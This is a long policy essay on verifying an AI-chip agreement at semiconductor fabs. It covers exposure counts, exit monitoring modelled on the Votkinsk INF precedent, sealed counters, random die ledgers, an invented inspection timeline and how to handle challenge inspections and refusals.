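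Every wafer has to pass through a lithography machine to become chips, so inspectors could count exposures there, but the count can reveal how often the fab repeats them. The machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, and on most machines the rectangle is at most 26 by 33 millimetres. A large AI die nearly fills it, so each die needs about one exposure per layer. If each wafer needs 60 exposures per layer and the design uses extreme ultraviolet light for 20 layers, 1,000 wafers require 1.2 million of these exposures. If the counter reads 1.23 million, inspectors who know the number of layers learn that the fab had to repeat about 2.5 percent of them. Without the number of layers, they can't work out the number of wafers.

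The counter would reveal less if it recorded only the wafers printed with one agreed photomask, since every wafer of that design needs that photomask's pattern. But a host with an unregistered copy of the photomask could then print extra wafers without affecting the count.

Inspectors could compare the declared number of chips with deliveries of the memory stacks that other companies supply for packaging. This check doesn't involve the fab's yield or require inspectors to see any wafers. If each chip needs six stacks, the declared chips need 162,000 stacks and the diverted ones another 18,000. The host could evade the check by sending bare dies to a packaging plant that inspectors don't visit, so it would also have to cover the memory makers' other customers.

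### Instruments, purchases and exits

In the hypothetical scheme for chip accounts, Baker lists three ways to catch a declared fab that under-reports its output: putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring the fab's purchases, and continuously monitoring its exits.

The instruments would be the most informative and the most intrusive. A meter that read an etching machine's power use every second would show how long each stage of a recipe lasts. A monthly total for the whole building would reveal almost nothing about the process, but it also wouldn't distinguish AI chips from phone processors. Wasil and colleagues see a similar limit in monitoring data centres, where coarse measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

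A rival could learn from a full list of purchases that the fab had started using a new material. Inspectors could ask only about blank wafers, but those records would be too crude to reveal a small diversion. A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month uses 150,000 in a quarter, so the 111 extra wafers would be less than 0.1 percent of the total and hard to distinguish from spares, test wafers and breakages. Purchase records are more likely to expose a whole undeclared production line.

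Exit monitoring poses the least risk to process secrets, because inspectors stay outside and see only what the plant ships. They would still learn about its sales, and perhaps about individual customers' orders.

Baker judges that instruments on the machines could be highly reliable when combined with searches for hidden machines, random checks of stored chips and a waiting period before anyone destroys old chips. But the scheme is meant to detect "very large numbers" of missing chips, and 3,000 may be too few to detect.

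### Exit monitoring at Votkinsk

The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk is the best-known example of exit monitoring. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, including the SS-20, which Votkinsk had assembled. The plant was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and canisters and left in similar railcars. The Soviet Union could therefore have sent out SS-20s disguised as SS-25s. The second stages were easier to tell apart because the SS-20's was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

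Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. The treaty's inspection protocol required the Soviet side to declare every missile-sized shipment before it reached the gate. Inspectors measured canisters from the outside. Eight times a year, they could have one opened and look at the missile inside without removing it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* contains further rules from December 1989. The plant had one railway line and one road leading out. Inspectors could look inside any railcar or lorry cargo section at least 14 metres long, but they did not weigh vehicles. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment and have it removed if it could do anything unconnected with the inspection.

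Eight viewings a year give only moderate protection. If the plant had shipped a hypothetical 80 missiles a year, ten of them banned, eight random viewings would have found at least one banned missile about two-thirds of the time. The United States therefore wanted to scan the missiles routinely. It brought in CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, to measure the length and diameter of the second stage.

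The Soviet side feared that CargoScan would show more of the missile than its dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). In late February 1990, Soviet officials also questioned how the Americans would store the data on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate the machine together and whether the X-rays were safe. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the dispute escalated on 1 March, when a railcar carrying a missile left the plant and the Soviet side refused to have it scanned. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar under constant observation in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the problem.

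On 9 March, Soviet officials announced that they would move the railcar out. Inspectors had the canister opened and looked at the missile, which left without a scan, as did two more after manual checks. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty entitled the Americans to measure, and CargoScan was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The monitoring continued until 31 May 2001, according to the US defence agency DTRA.

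A fab and its inspectors could have the same argument about a sealed counter, so they would need to agree before the first shipment on what the device records, where it keeps the data and which simpler check applies if it isn't ready. A count can also disclose legitimate production, as it did at Votkinsk. The inspectors' monthly reports gave the number of vehicles that had left carrying declared missiles, so the United States received a running total of missiles that the INF Treaty did not limit.

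The Soviet inspectors used much simpler equipment at a private rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they had four television cameras, compared with the Americans' 28, and measured vehicles with a striped pole. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but inspectors only had to measure cargo that might be big enough to contain a missile stage.

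Fab inspectors would have no such shortcut. Three thousand bare dies, each 800 square millimetres and as thick as a standard wafer, would weigh a little over 4 kilograms and fill less than two litres, so one person could carry them out in a backpack. Exit monitoring would therefore have to cover bags, waste containers and empty gas cylinders as well as lorries. The fab's own guards could search staff while inspectors watched, but a leading fab has thousands of employees and several shifts a day.

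### Bands and delays

If a fab declares its chip count as a range, as in some chemical declarations, it can hide as many diverted chips as the range is wide. With 60,000 die sites, a range of 3,000 chips could conceal the whole diversion and still reveal the yield to within 5 percentage points. A narrower range would let inspectors detect smaller diversions but would reveal the yield more precisely.

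The fab could instead declare the exact number of chips and give only a range for the number of wafers, which makes more sense because an AI agreement would be concerned with the chips. If the fab declared 27,000 chips from "800 to 1,200 wafers", a reader would learn only that the yield was between about 38 and 56 percent. But the fab could have started the 111 extra wafers without going outside the range.

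The fab could also wait two years to disclose the exact number of wafers. The host would commit to the number immediately with a hash, as with the chip layout. Yields usually improve during a process's first years, so a two-year-old number would reveal less about what each chip costs today. However, inspectors might not discover a false declaration until the diverted chips had been in use for two years. Eventual disclosure might deter a host that expects to be held to account, but it would not stop one that needs the chips for a single urgent project.

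### A counter that reports only agreement

A sealed counter could compare exact numbers straight away without showing them to the inspectors. Sensors at the start of the line and at the test equipment would send their counts to a computer sealed by both sides. For each batch, the computer would check that the good dies, rejects and losses add up to the number of die sites, and that the good dies match the declaration. It would output only "agrees" or "does not agree". The inspectors would know that 27,000 chips had passed the test, but not how many wafers they came from.

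The two sides would need to allow a margin for broken wafers and sensor errors. If the margin were 2 percent of the 60,000 sites, a host could divert 1,200 dies every quarter, or 4,800 a year, without setting off an alarm. The computer should also add up the differences over several quarters, because a steady diversion would accumulate while random counting errors would partly cancel out.

The sensors matter more than the computer. If both counts came from the fab's production database, "agrees" would show only that the database was consistent with itself. A separate sensor could count the wafers as a robot lifts them out of a carrier, without recording anything about the process. Inspectors could test the sensor by choosing a number on the spot and having the host send through that many wafers.

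A faulty sensor could cause the computer to report "does not agree", and an honest host might then have to open its records and reveal the yield. The agreement should let the two sides replace the sensor and repeat the count for the next batch before the host has to do this. It should also forbid inspectors from trying different declarations to work out the hidden number.

### A ledger opened at random

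A ledger would let inspectors check individual dies as well as the total. The fab would number every die by its wafer and position, record what happened to it, and commit to the whole list. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and the host would reveal only those entries and present the matching dies. For similar checks at data centres and storage sites, Baker suggests that operators could be required to keep each chip for a minimum time, so that they could not claim the chosen chips had just left.

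The random choice could itself reveal the yield. If inspectors opened 300 of the 60,000 entries and found 135 good dies, they could estimate the yield at 45 percent, give or take about 6 percentage points. They should instead draw fixed numbers of good dies and rejects, such as 150 of each. The host would also have to add blank entries to the list of rejects to hide its length, and the sealed computer would skip the blanks during the draw.

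The ledger would also help inspectors after the chips left the fab. Scher and Thiergart propose locating AI chips at a starting point, for example by monitoring fabs, and then keeping them under watch. If a data centre held a chip whose number was not among the ledger's good dies, that would be strong evidence of diversion. If the 3,000 diverted chips were among 100,000 in a declared data centre, inspectors who checked 99 random chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the diverted chips don't carry copied numbers, and the check would miss chips in a secret data centre.

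### How 3,000 chips could escape

| Method | What inspectors learn | How 3,000 chips could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1,000 wafers, 27,000 good dies, 33,000 rejects and a yield of 45 percent | The fab records working dies as rejects, or leaves 111 wafers off the list |
| Exit counting alone | 27,000 chips left the plant | The others leave as another product, as waste or in a bag |
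| Sealed comparison | The counts agree with the declaration | The fab feeds false test results into the counter, or extra wafers bypass its sensors |

Fully disclosing the yield reveals the host's secret and still doesn't show whether the host reported all its chips. Chance alone would typically change the total from 1,000 wafers by only about 120 chips, so it would not explain a shortfall of 3,000. But the inspectors don't know what yield to expect, and an honest fab with slightly more defects would also report 45 percent.

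Inspectors could compare products to look for a contradiction. If the fab's true yield were 50 percent, data from phone processors made on the same line would suggest about 0.087 defects per square centimetre, while the false figure for AI chips would suggest 0.10. This difference is small enough to have an innocent explanation, such as a more difficult design. The comparison would also expose the yields of customers outside the agreement, unless the sealed computer performed it.

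### Working dies in the scrap

If the 3,000 working dies were still among the 33,000 rejects, inspectors would need to retest only 32 random rejects for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The tester should show only whether a die works, because the type of fault could reveal a problem in the process. One working die would not prove cheating, since a dirty test contact can make a good die fail, but several would be hard to explain.

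A host that had already removed the 3,000 working dies would have to replace them, perhaps with broken ones from an earlier batch. Inspectors could catch this by checking the numbers of a few rejects against the ledger. A dead die's number may not be readable electrically, so the fab would have to mark it where inspectors can read it with a microscope.

The rejects also have to stay out of circulation after the count. For chips at the end of their lives, Baker suggests having inspectors or cameras watch their destruction, or storing them until they are obsolete. Storing a fab's rejects would be cheap, because 33,000 dies fill only about 20 litres. But anyone who knew the rejects' volume could estimate the yield, so the fab should mix in scrap from other products before both sides seal the container.

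### Chips with parts disabled

If the agreement counted only chips above a certain performance, a host could also misuse the practice of selling chips with some units switched off. It could switch off enough units in 3,000 perfect dies to bring them below the limit, ship them as an uncounted product, and have someone switch the units on again later. Switching them on again would be easy if a software setting had disabled them, but much harder if the fab had burned out tiny fuses on the chip.

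The safest rule would be to count every working die of the covered design as one chip, whatever its grade. A package with two large dies would count as two chips. Grades would help a competitor estimate defect density, and this rule would let the declaration leave them out.

A country with a limit on its total computing power would object to counting a chip with half its units disabled as a whole one. The agreement could give such chips a lower weight if the fab had disabled the units permanently and inspectors could test a sample. The country would then have to choose between claiming the lower weight, which would disclose how many weaker chips it makes, and using up more of its limit to keep that number secret.

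## A fab inspection from notice to report

An inspection team would have to fit all these methods into a few days at one site. The inspection in this section is invented, as is every number without a named source. It takes place at the fab from the earlier examples, which has just declared 27,000 AI chips from a batch of 1,000 wafers. The agreement requires an identity circuit in each chip.

### Preparing the site

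The facility agreement settles as much as possible before the first visit, because the Samsung cases showed how long people can argue about a single process name. It also requires the fab to keep each batch for ten days after declaring it. The fab therefore has to declare each batch before it knows whether inspectors will come, as in the "mailbox" system at enrichment plants, and it can't claim that the dies they choose have just left the site.

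Governments approve the inspectors long before any visit. They receive each proposed inspector's nationality, qualifications and professional experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*. The host government in this example clears all the proposed inspectors under its export-control laws at the same time, because a separate licence application for each visit would take longer than the notice period. It also issues two-year multiple-entry visas, as the OPCW expects of its member states.

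The company then draws up a sensitivity map, a floor plan that marks what it will cover in each place and what it will offer if the inspectors can't see enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* similarly advises chemical companies to plan tour routes that avoid sensitive areas. But the fab's map has no completely closed areas. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where a British official said that no building in his country's trial inspections had been too sensitive for some form of access. The map would be very useful to a thief, so it stays at the plant in a jointly sealed container.

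The inspectors' instruments are also already on site, in a storeroom that both sides have sealed. Checking the seals takes a few minutes, whereas Tucker says a host that insisted on examining every piece of equipment at the airport could take four to six hours.

Finally, the two sides rehearse on an older production line, where a mistake would reveal less. Chemical inspectors and their hosts already hold mock inspections. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* describes one at a working plant. *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, a Chinese report on carrying out the Convention, describes an exercise in which the inspectors spoke English and worked through an interpreter. Interpreters would matter at a fab too. Tucker reports that during a mock inspection in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese,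 and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. After the fab's rehearsal, the company's engineers read the inspectors' notes to work out what a competitor could learn from them.

### Notice, briefing and random draw

The inspectorate gives notice at 8 a.m. on a Monday, 48 hours before its team arrives. This is also the minimum notice for a Schedule 2 chemical plant, and it gives the host time to find escorts and clear the laboratory. The fab has already declared the batch and must freeze its records within an hour of the notice, so the inspection doesn't rely on surprise. If it did, 48 hours would be far too long, since a fab can move a carrier in minutes. Between these visits, pairs of inspectors occasionally walk the production floor at two hours' notice, as at centrifuge plants.

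Production continues while the records are frozen. The fab's computers save a copy of the die ledger, the list of photomasks and the position of every carrier, and the host sends the inspectors a hash of that copy. The inspectors can use the hash to detect any later edits. But the host could have falsified the records before Monday, so the inspectors still need to compare the records with the actual dies, masks and carriers.

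When the inspectors arrive, the company briefs them. The Convention allows up to three hours, though UKNA finds that one is usually enough. Tucker writes that some of the best briefings came from chemical companies and some of the worst from US military sites, which tended to reveal as little as possible. The fab would do better to mention anything unusual during the briefing, such as a locked room that belongs to a military customer, than to let the inspectors discover it themselves.

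The two sides then use the joint random draw described earlier to choose 299 dies from different wafers, ten of which will go under the microscope. They also draw 32 rejects for retesting, four storage bays to open and five detours from the set route across the floor.

The workshop's experts pointed out that random selection works best for places that look alike and have the same purpose. It therefore suits storage bays better than a single suspicious room. In the workshop's fictional case, the host let inspectors into five randomly chosen rooms out of 15 in a research building. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the host refused to show it because it was not among the five chosen.

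| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The host receives notice and stops shipments from the batch |
| 1 | The host sends the hash of its frozen records |
| 48 | The team arrives, and both sides check the seals on the instruments |
| 49–51 | Briefing and safety training |
| 51–52 | Random draw |
| 52–60 | Inspectors visit the six zones; host staff fetch the dies, and both sides photograph their edges |
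| 72–81 | Electrical tests of the 299 dies and 32 rejects; technicians prepare the first of the ten dies for the microscopes |
| 76–110 | Four microscopes image the ten dies |
| 96–106 | Return visits and the stock count |
| 110–120 | Time in reserve for repeated tests |
| 120–130 | Joint review, report and departure |

The microscopes largely determine how long the visit lasts. Imaging one layer of one square millimetre takes 11 hours, and four microscopes need three rounds to image ten dies. Two inspectors have to work late to change the dies, but otherwise the instruments can run overnight under seal. The electrical tests are quicker. At three minutes per die, two testers need about seven and a half hours for all 299. The inspection itself takes 69 hours, well below the 96 that the Convention allows at a Schedule 2 plant.

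### What inspectors see in each zone

| Zone | Question | What inspectors see | What the host covers | If the host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | Do the records match the declaration? | Ledger entries and carrier movements they choose | Recipes, prices, customers' names, the yield | A host employee looks up the entry while they watch |
| Production floor | Has the fab added machines, doors or storage? | Outsides of machines, doors, carrier labels | Recipe screens, open chambers, serial numbers | A view from the next aisle, or a camera they direct |
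| Lithography bay | Are there more lithography machines than the fab declared? | The number and types of machines | Screens, settings, exposure counts | A host employee films the bay without a flash |
| Mask store | Are there unregistered masks for AI chips? | Labels, and a blurred view of masks they choose | The fine pattern, other customers' product names | The box stays sealed until the mask's owner agrees |
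| Test floor | Does the identity circuit work, and are the rejects faulty? | Pass or fail for each chosen die | Wafer maps, fault types, the number of rejects | The joint laboratory tests the die |
| Shipping | Has the fab sent out undeclared chips? | Parcels they choose, and the answer from the sealed counter | Customers' names and addresses | The parcel stays on site under seal |

The blurred view in the mask store relies on AI chips being large. The mask for a large AI die carries one big rectangle, while a mask for phone processors usually carries several copies of a smaller die. A camera that can't show anything smaller than a millimetre would show the difference but hide every transistor and wire. This wouldn't work for an AI processor assembled from several small dies, so the inspectors would need to compare the masks for those dies with the committed layout.

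In the offices, inspectors can check the fab's stock without learning the yield. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests an equation for chemical plants: opening stock plus production should equal transfers plus closing stock. If this fab began the period with 2,000 AI dies, made 27,000 and shipped 1,500, it should now have 27,500. The inspectors can count the trays and open a few at random. The equation leaves out wafers and rejects, so only the retests can catch working dies that the fab recorded as failures.

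The laboratory also needs a fallback in case the inspectors doubt the "match" lamp. Chemical inspectors have had this problem with their blinded analyser. Tucker explains that it has five levels of blinding, and that at the strictest the chemist sees only yes or no and can't tell whether the machine is working properly. The team can't easily change the level during an inspection without a second machine. The workshop's experts preferred an unblinded analysis with the host present. At the fab, the inspectors first test the lamp with altered layouts. If a die still gives a doubtful result, two inspectors may look at the disputed cells on a screen while the host watches, but they may not keep a copy.

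### What leaves the site

On Saturday, the last day, the two sides review every note and image together. During the visit, the inspectors have kept their papers in a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave, as UKNA describes for chemical inspections. The host has taken the photographs and given the inspectors a copy of each. The fab uses a digital camera because film would be awkward in a clean room. The workshop's experts expected inspectors to use instant film because digital pictures are too easy to manipulate. To guard against this, both sides write down a hash of each picture as soon as the host takes it.

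The dies, pictures and detailed notes stay at the fab in containers that both sides seal. The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site forbids challenge inspectors to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant, and the fab's agreement applies the same rule to routine visits. The host checks that the team's computers are empty. The inspectors leave with the signed report, the seal numbers and the hashes. The report might contain this passage:

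The team tested one die from each of 299 wafers. One die failed its first test but passed two repeats, and three more dies from the same wafer also passed. All ten dies checked against the committed layout matched it, and none of the 32 rejects checked worked. The stock count and the sealed counter matched the declaration. The team entered all 23 places it asked to enter, though a gas alarm delayed one entry by five hours.

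The host can ask the inspectors to remove a secret from the report, but not a finding it dislikes. "Agreed findings" means that the two sides agree on the measurements and on what may leave the site. They don't have to agree on every conclusion, because a host that had cheated would withhold its agreement. If they disagree about what a measurement means, the report includes both views. UKNA's template for the inspectors' report has an annex for the host's comments.

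The report also needs to distinguish clerical mistakes from serious problems. According to UKNA, small differences between a company's declaration and what inspectors find are common, and the OPCW usually asks the company to correct them next time. A more serious omission becomes an "issue requiring further attention", which stays open until the company and its government act. At the fab, a misspelled company name would be a clerical mistake, while a missing tray of dies would be an issue requiring further attention.

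### Staff and cost

The team has eight members: a leader, two records specialists, two people for the production floor and three for the laboratory. At least one of the records specialists should speak the host's language. A routine chemical inspection team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if it takes samples, but it doesn't have to test hundreds of objects. Three government officials escort the team, as in Britain. The company assigns about 16 employees to guide visitors, fetch dies, run tests and find records.

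Eight inspectors spend four days on site, or 32 inspector-days. Four such visits a year would take 128 inspector-days, and four one-day floor visits by two inspectors would add eight, for a total of 136. In a rough cost calculation, Baker cites an IAEA account of the annual stocktaking at a large nuclear plant, which can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or as many as 140 inspector-days. A year of inspections at the fab would therefore take about as much inspector time as the most demanding nuclear stocktaking.

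The total would still be small because there are few leading-edge fabs. If an agreement covered 30 fabs on this schedule, inspectors would make 240 visits a year, compared with the 2,900 annual inspections that Baker gives for the IAEA. The visits would take about 4,100 inspector-days. If each inspector spent 100 days a year on site, the inspectorate would need around 40 inspectors, plus people to analyse results, maintain instruments and watch the exits.

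Interruptions to production could cost much more than the inspectors' time. Baker estimates that nuclear inspections cost about 0.002 percent of world economic output in lost production, assuming the average plant loses two days a year. For AI chips, Baker estimates 0.006 percent, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that AI chips make up the whole world economy and that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. But this estimate mainly concerns data centres, and Baker assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without stopping production. If they can't, Baker warns, costs could be much higher.

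If the invented fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, it loses about 1,640 wafers of production for each day the whole plant is stopped, which is more than the entire batch under inspection. The inspectors therefore look at machines from the outside and draw their dies from storage, so the production line can keep running. The main remaining burden on the fab is a wait of up to ten days before it can ship each batch.

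### A challenge over a hidden line

Three months later, another government requests a challenge inspection at the same site. Satellite images show new cooling equipment on a building the fab has declared as a warehouse. A former employee claims the building contains a second production line, which makes AI chips without the identity circuit.

If the agreement used the Convention's deadlines, inspectors might not enter the building until 39 hours after the notice, or 120 hours if the building lay outside the declared perimeter and the two sides disputed the boundary. A host could change a lot in that time. The times in the following table are rough guesses.

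| Time after notice | What the host could change | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Screens, product names, the positions of carriers | Earlier copies of the records, if the inspectors have their hashes |
| Hours | Masks, finished dies and most of the wafers | Machines, pipes, power use, maintenance logs |
| One or two days | The apparent product, by loading wafers for phone processors | Staff who know what the line made last week |
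| Weeks | The machines | Marks on the floor, suppliers' records, satellite images of the removal |

A line that starts 1,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one holds about 3,000 unfinished wafers. The wafers fill 120 carriers and weigh around 380 kilograms without the carriers, so the host could remove them all in a single lorry before the inspectors arrived. It couldn't remove the machines in that time, so the team should look first for a production line and then for the chips it made. Utility bills and maintenance records could help show how long the machines had been running.

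Travel also takes time. In the workshop's scenario, the 30 inspectors had to split up across four flights because the airlines had too few seats. The host made the advance party wait at the airport until everyone else had arrived and the equipment checks were complete. The team reached the site 33 hours after its first members had landed, and the host delayed entry until the full 108 hours had passed. Tucker reports that the OPCW considers the host's monitoring of the exits in the meantime "utterly lacking in credibility".

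Gowning and safety training would take only an hour or two. Looking inside a machine would take much longer, because the host would first have to finish or remove the wafers and pump out toxic gases, then run test wafers before resuming production. If this took a day per machine, inspectors could open only a few in the 84 hours they have. But they don't need to see inside a machine to establish that a warehouse contains a production line.

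Legal clearance could be a bigger obstacle. If the clearance covered only the areas in the facility agreement, the host could truthfully say it needed weeks to get a licence for an undeclared building. The clearance should therefore cover the whole site, including places where the host says there is no controlled technology.

Even a team of 30 would have only ten people inspecting at any time, because in the cycle Tucker describes, each inspector spends eight hours inspecting, eight on reports and support, and eight resting. If two of those ten watched each of four exits, only two would be free to enter the building. Over the 84 hours, the team would use 105 inspector-days, more than three times as many as a routine visit.

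In the fictional case, the host sent almost all its workers home, which let it seal every gate but one. Inspectors could then move around more freely, but they lost time while the host looked for keys. A fab that runs day and night could hardly send everyone home, and doing so would remove the people who knew what the line had been making. If the agreement allowed two resident inspectors near the gate, as at Votkinsk, they could start watching the warehouse doors within an hour of the notice. That would probably help more than adding people to the team that arrives two days later.

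### Settling a dispute at the door

Suppose the inspectors enter the warehouse and find rows of covered machines. The host says this is a pilot line, where engineers develop the next process before moving it to the main plant, and that it sells none of the chips. The explanation is plausible, and if it is true, the building contains the company's most valuable secrets. Tucker likewise names research laboratories and pilot plants as generally the most sensitive parts of commercial chemical sites. The facility agreement gives the two sides five steps to follow, with a time limit for each of the first four:

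1. **Another angle, within 30 minutes.** The inspectors look in from the doorway, or the host lifts part of a cover. They can see that the machines make chips, but not what kind.
2. **One inspector alone, within two hours.** The team proposes three people and the host picks one. She counts the machines of each type. A pilot line may need only one or two of most types, whereas a production line needs many of the same kind to keep wafers moving.
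3. **A measurement by the host, within six hours.** The inspector chooses 20 carriers. Host staff lift a wafer from each and hold it in front of the blurred camera, which shows the size of the dies. If a fifth of the carriers held wafers for large AI chips, she would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.
4. **A sealed area, for up to seven days.** The two sides seal the evidence while their governments discuss it. They seal chosen wafers rather than the machines, because wafers elsewhere on the line could spoil if they waited too long for their next step.
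5. **A recorded refusal.** Both sides sign a note of what the inspectors asked for, the host's reason, the alternatives it offered and the time of each offer.

The first three steps take at most eight and a half hours. If the host exceeds a limit, the inspection lasts that much longer, so the host gains nothing by dragging out an argument. The inspectors can skip a step that obviously can't answer their question. In this case, the view from the doorway wouldn't reveal what the line makes, but the wafers might. Even if the host had swapped in wafers with smaller dies, the number of machines would still be hard to explain.

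### When a refusal should count

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects factories that make medicines and medical devices, has had to decide which reasons to accept when a factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. US law treats a medicine as adulterated if its maker does any of these, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the medicine. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), a guidance document without legal force, gives examples of how the agency applies this rule.

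A factory may keep an inspector out of a sterile area until she has followed its gowning procedure or completed the required safety training. It may refuse photographs if it can document that they would harm the product, an exception that would suit the light-sensitive films in a lithography bay. It may also need more time to find records in storage or have them translated. But the FDA may object if a factory stops production to keep inspectors from watching, or leaves them in a conference room without the documents they need. It also objects if the factory sends its staff home and claims it isn't producing anything.

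A fab agreement could use a similar test. A refusal would count against the host if the inspectors' question was within their mandate, the facility agreement allowed the access they wanted, and the host had offered no other way to answer the question. It would also count if the host's reason turned out to be false. The consequence could resemble the American one, with other parties treating the batch as non-compliant until the host answered the question. They would not have to prove that the host had cheated. This would be harder to enforce against a government than against a drug company that wants to sell in the United States.

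How much a refusal reveals depends on how often honest hosts refuse. Suppose the inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that the warehouse hides a production line, and that a guilty host would refuse a certain request 60 percent of the time. If honest hosts refuse it only 5 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a hidden line to 57 percent. If honest hosts refuse it 40 percent of the time, because it would expose valuable recipes, the probability rises only to 14 percent. Inspectors can therefore learn much more from a refusal if they ask for something an honest host could easily give, such as letting one person count machines, than if they ask the company to uncover a recipe screen.

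### Signs that an inspection is failing

Either side can undermine an inspection, sometimes without meaning to.

| Failure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too much shrouding | Covers that aren't on the sensitivity map, or more of them at each visit | The host explains each new cover or lifts part of it |
| A showpiece line | Few carriers moving; staff who can't answer routine questions | Inspectors choose a die from the ledger and ask to see the machines that made it |
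| Swapped samples | A die's edge doesn't match its photograph; a sample was out of sight | Both sides record the gap and draw again from the same wafer |
| Questions drifting towards recipes | The answer couldn't change any finding | The leader withdraws the question or explains in writing why it matters |
| Vague findings | No numbers, places or times | The facility agreement fixes what each finding must contain |

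A showpiece line can be hard to recognise because a good host also prepares for visitors. In the British trial inspections that Tucker describes, inspectors became suspicious when the host seemed too helpful, and felt that they were being led. But the workshop's participants warned against assuming that a host who suggests a route is hiding something, since it may be trying to cooperate. The random detours help inspectors tell the difference, because an honest host should be able to show an unplanned aisle almost as easily as a planned one.

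Inspectors may start asking about recipes out of professional curiosity. Knowing how many etching machines are in a bay helps them establish what the plant could produce. An engineer might naturally ask next why the wafer goes through one machine twice, but the answer wouldn't help with that task. One such question could be a slip, but if the same inspector asks about the same step on three visits, she may be collecting information for someone. The host should log the questions from every visit so that it doesn't miss such a pattern.

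Vague findings can make an inspection useless. In the workshop's fictional case, the inspectors had some access to every building and found no listed chemicals in the few samples they took, but they left with unresolved ambiguities. The host's deputy foreign minister called the inspection frivolous and demanded compensation, and the government that had requested it had no clear result to cite.

The report on the warehouse could fail in the same way if it said only that inspectors had found "no evidence of undeclared production in the areas visited". A useful report would state that one inspector had counted 22 machines, no more than two of any type, and that none of the 20 wafers she chose carried a die larger than 200 square millimetres. It would also state that the host had refused to open a 40-square-metre room. Governments could then argue about that room, which would be too small for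 a production line but large enough to store wafers from one.
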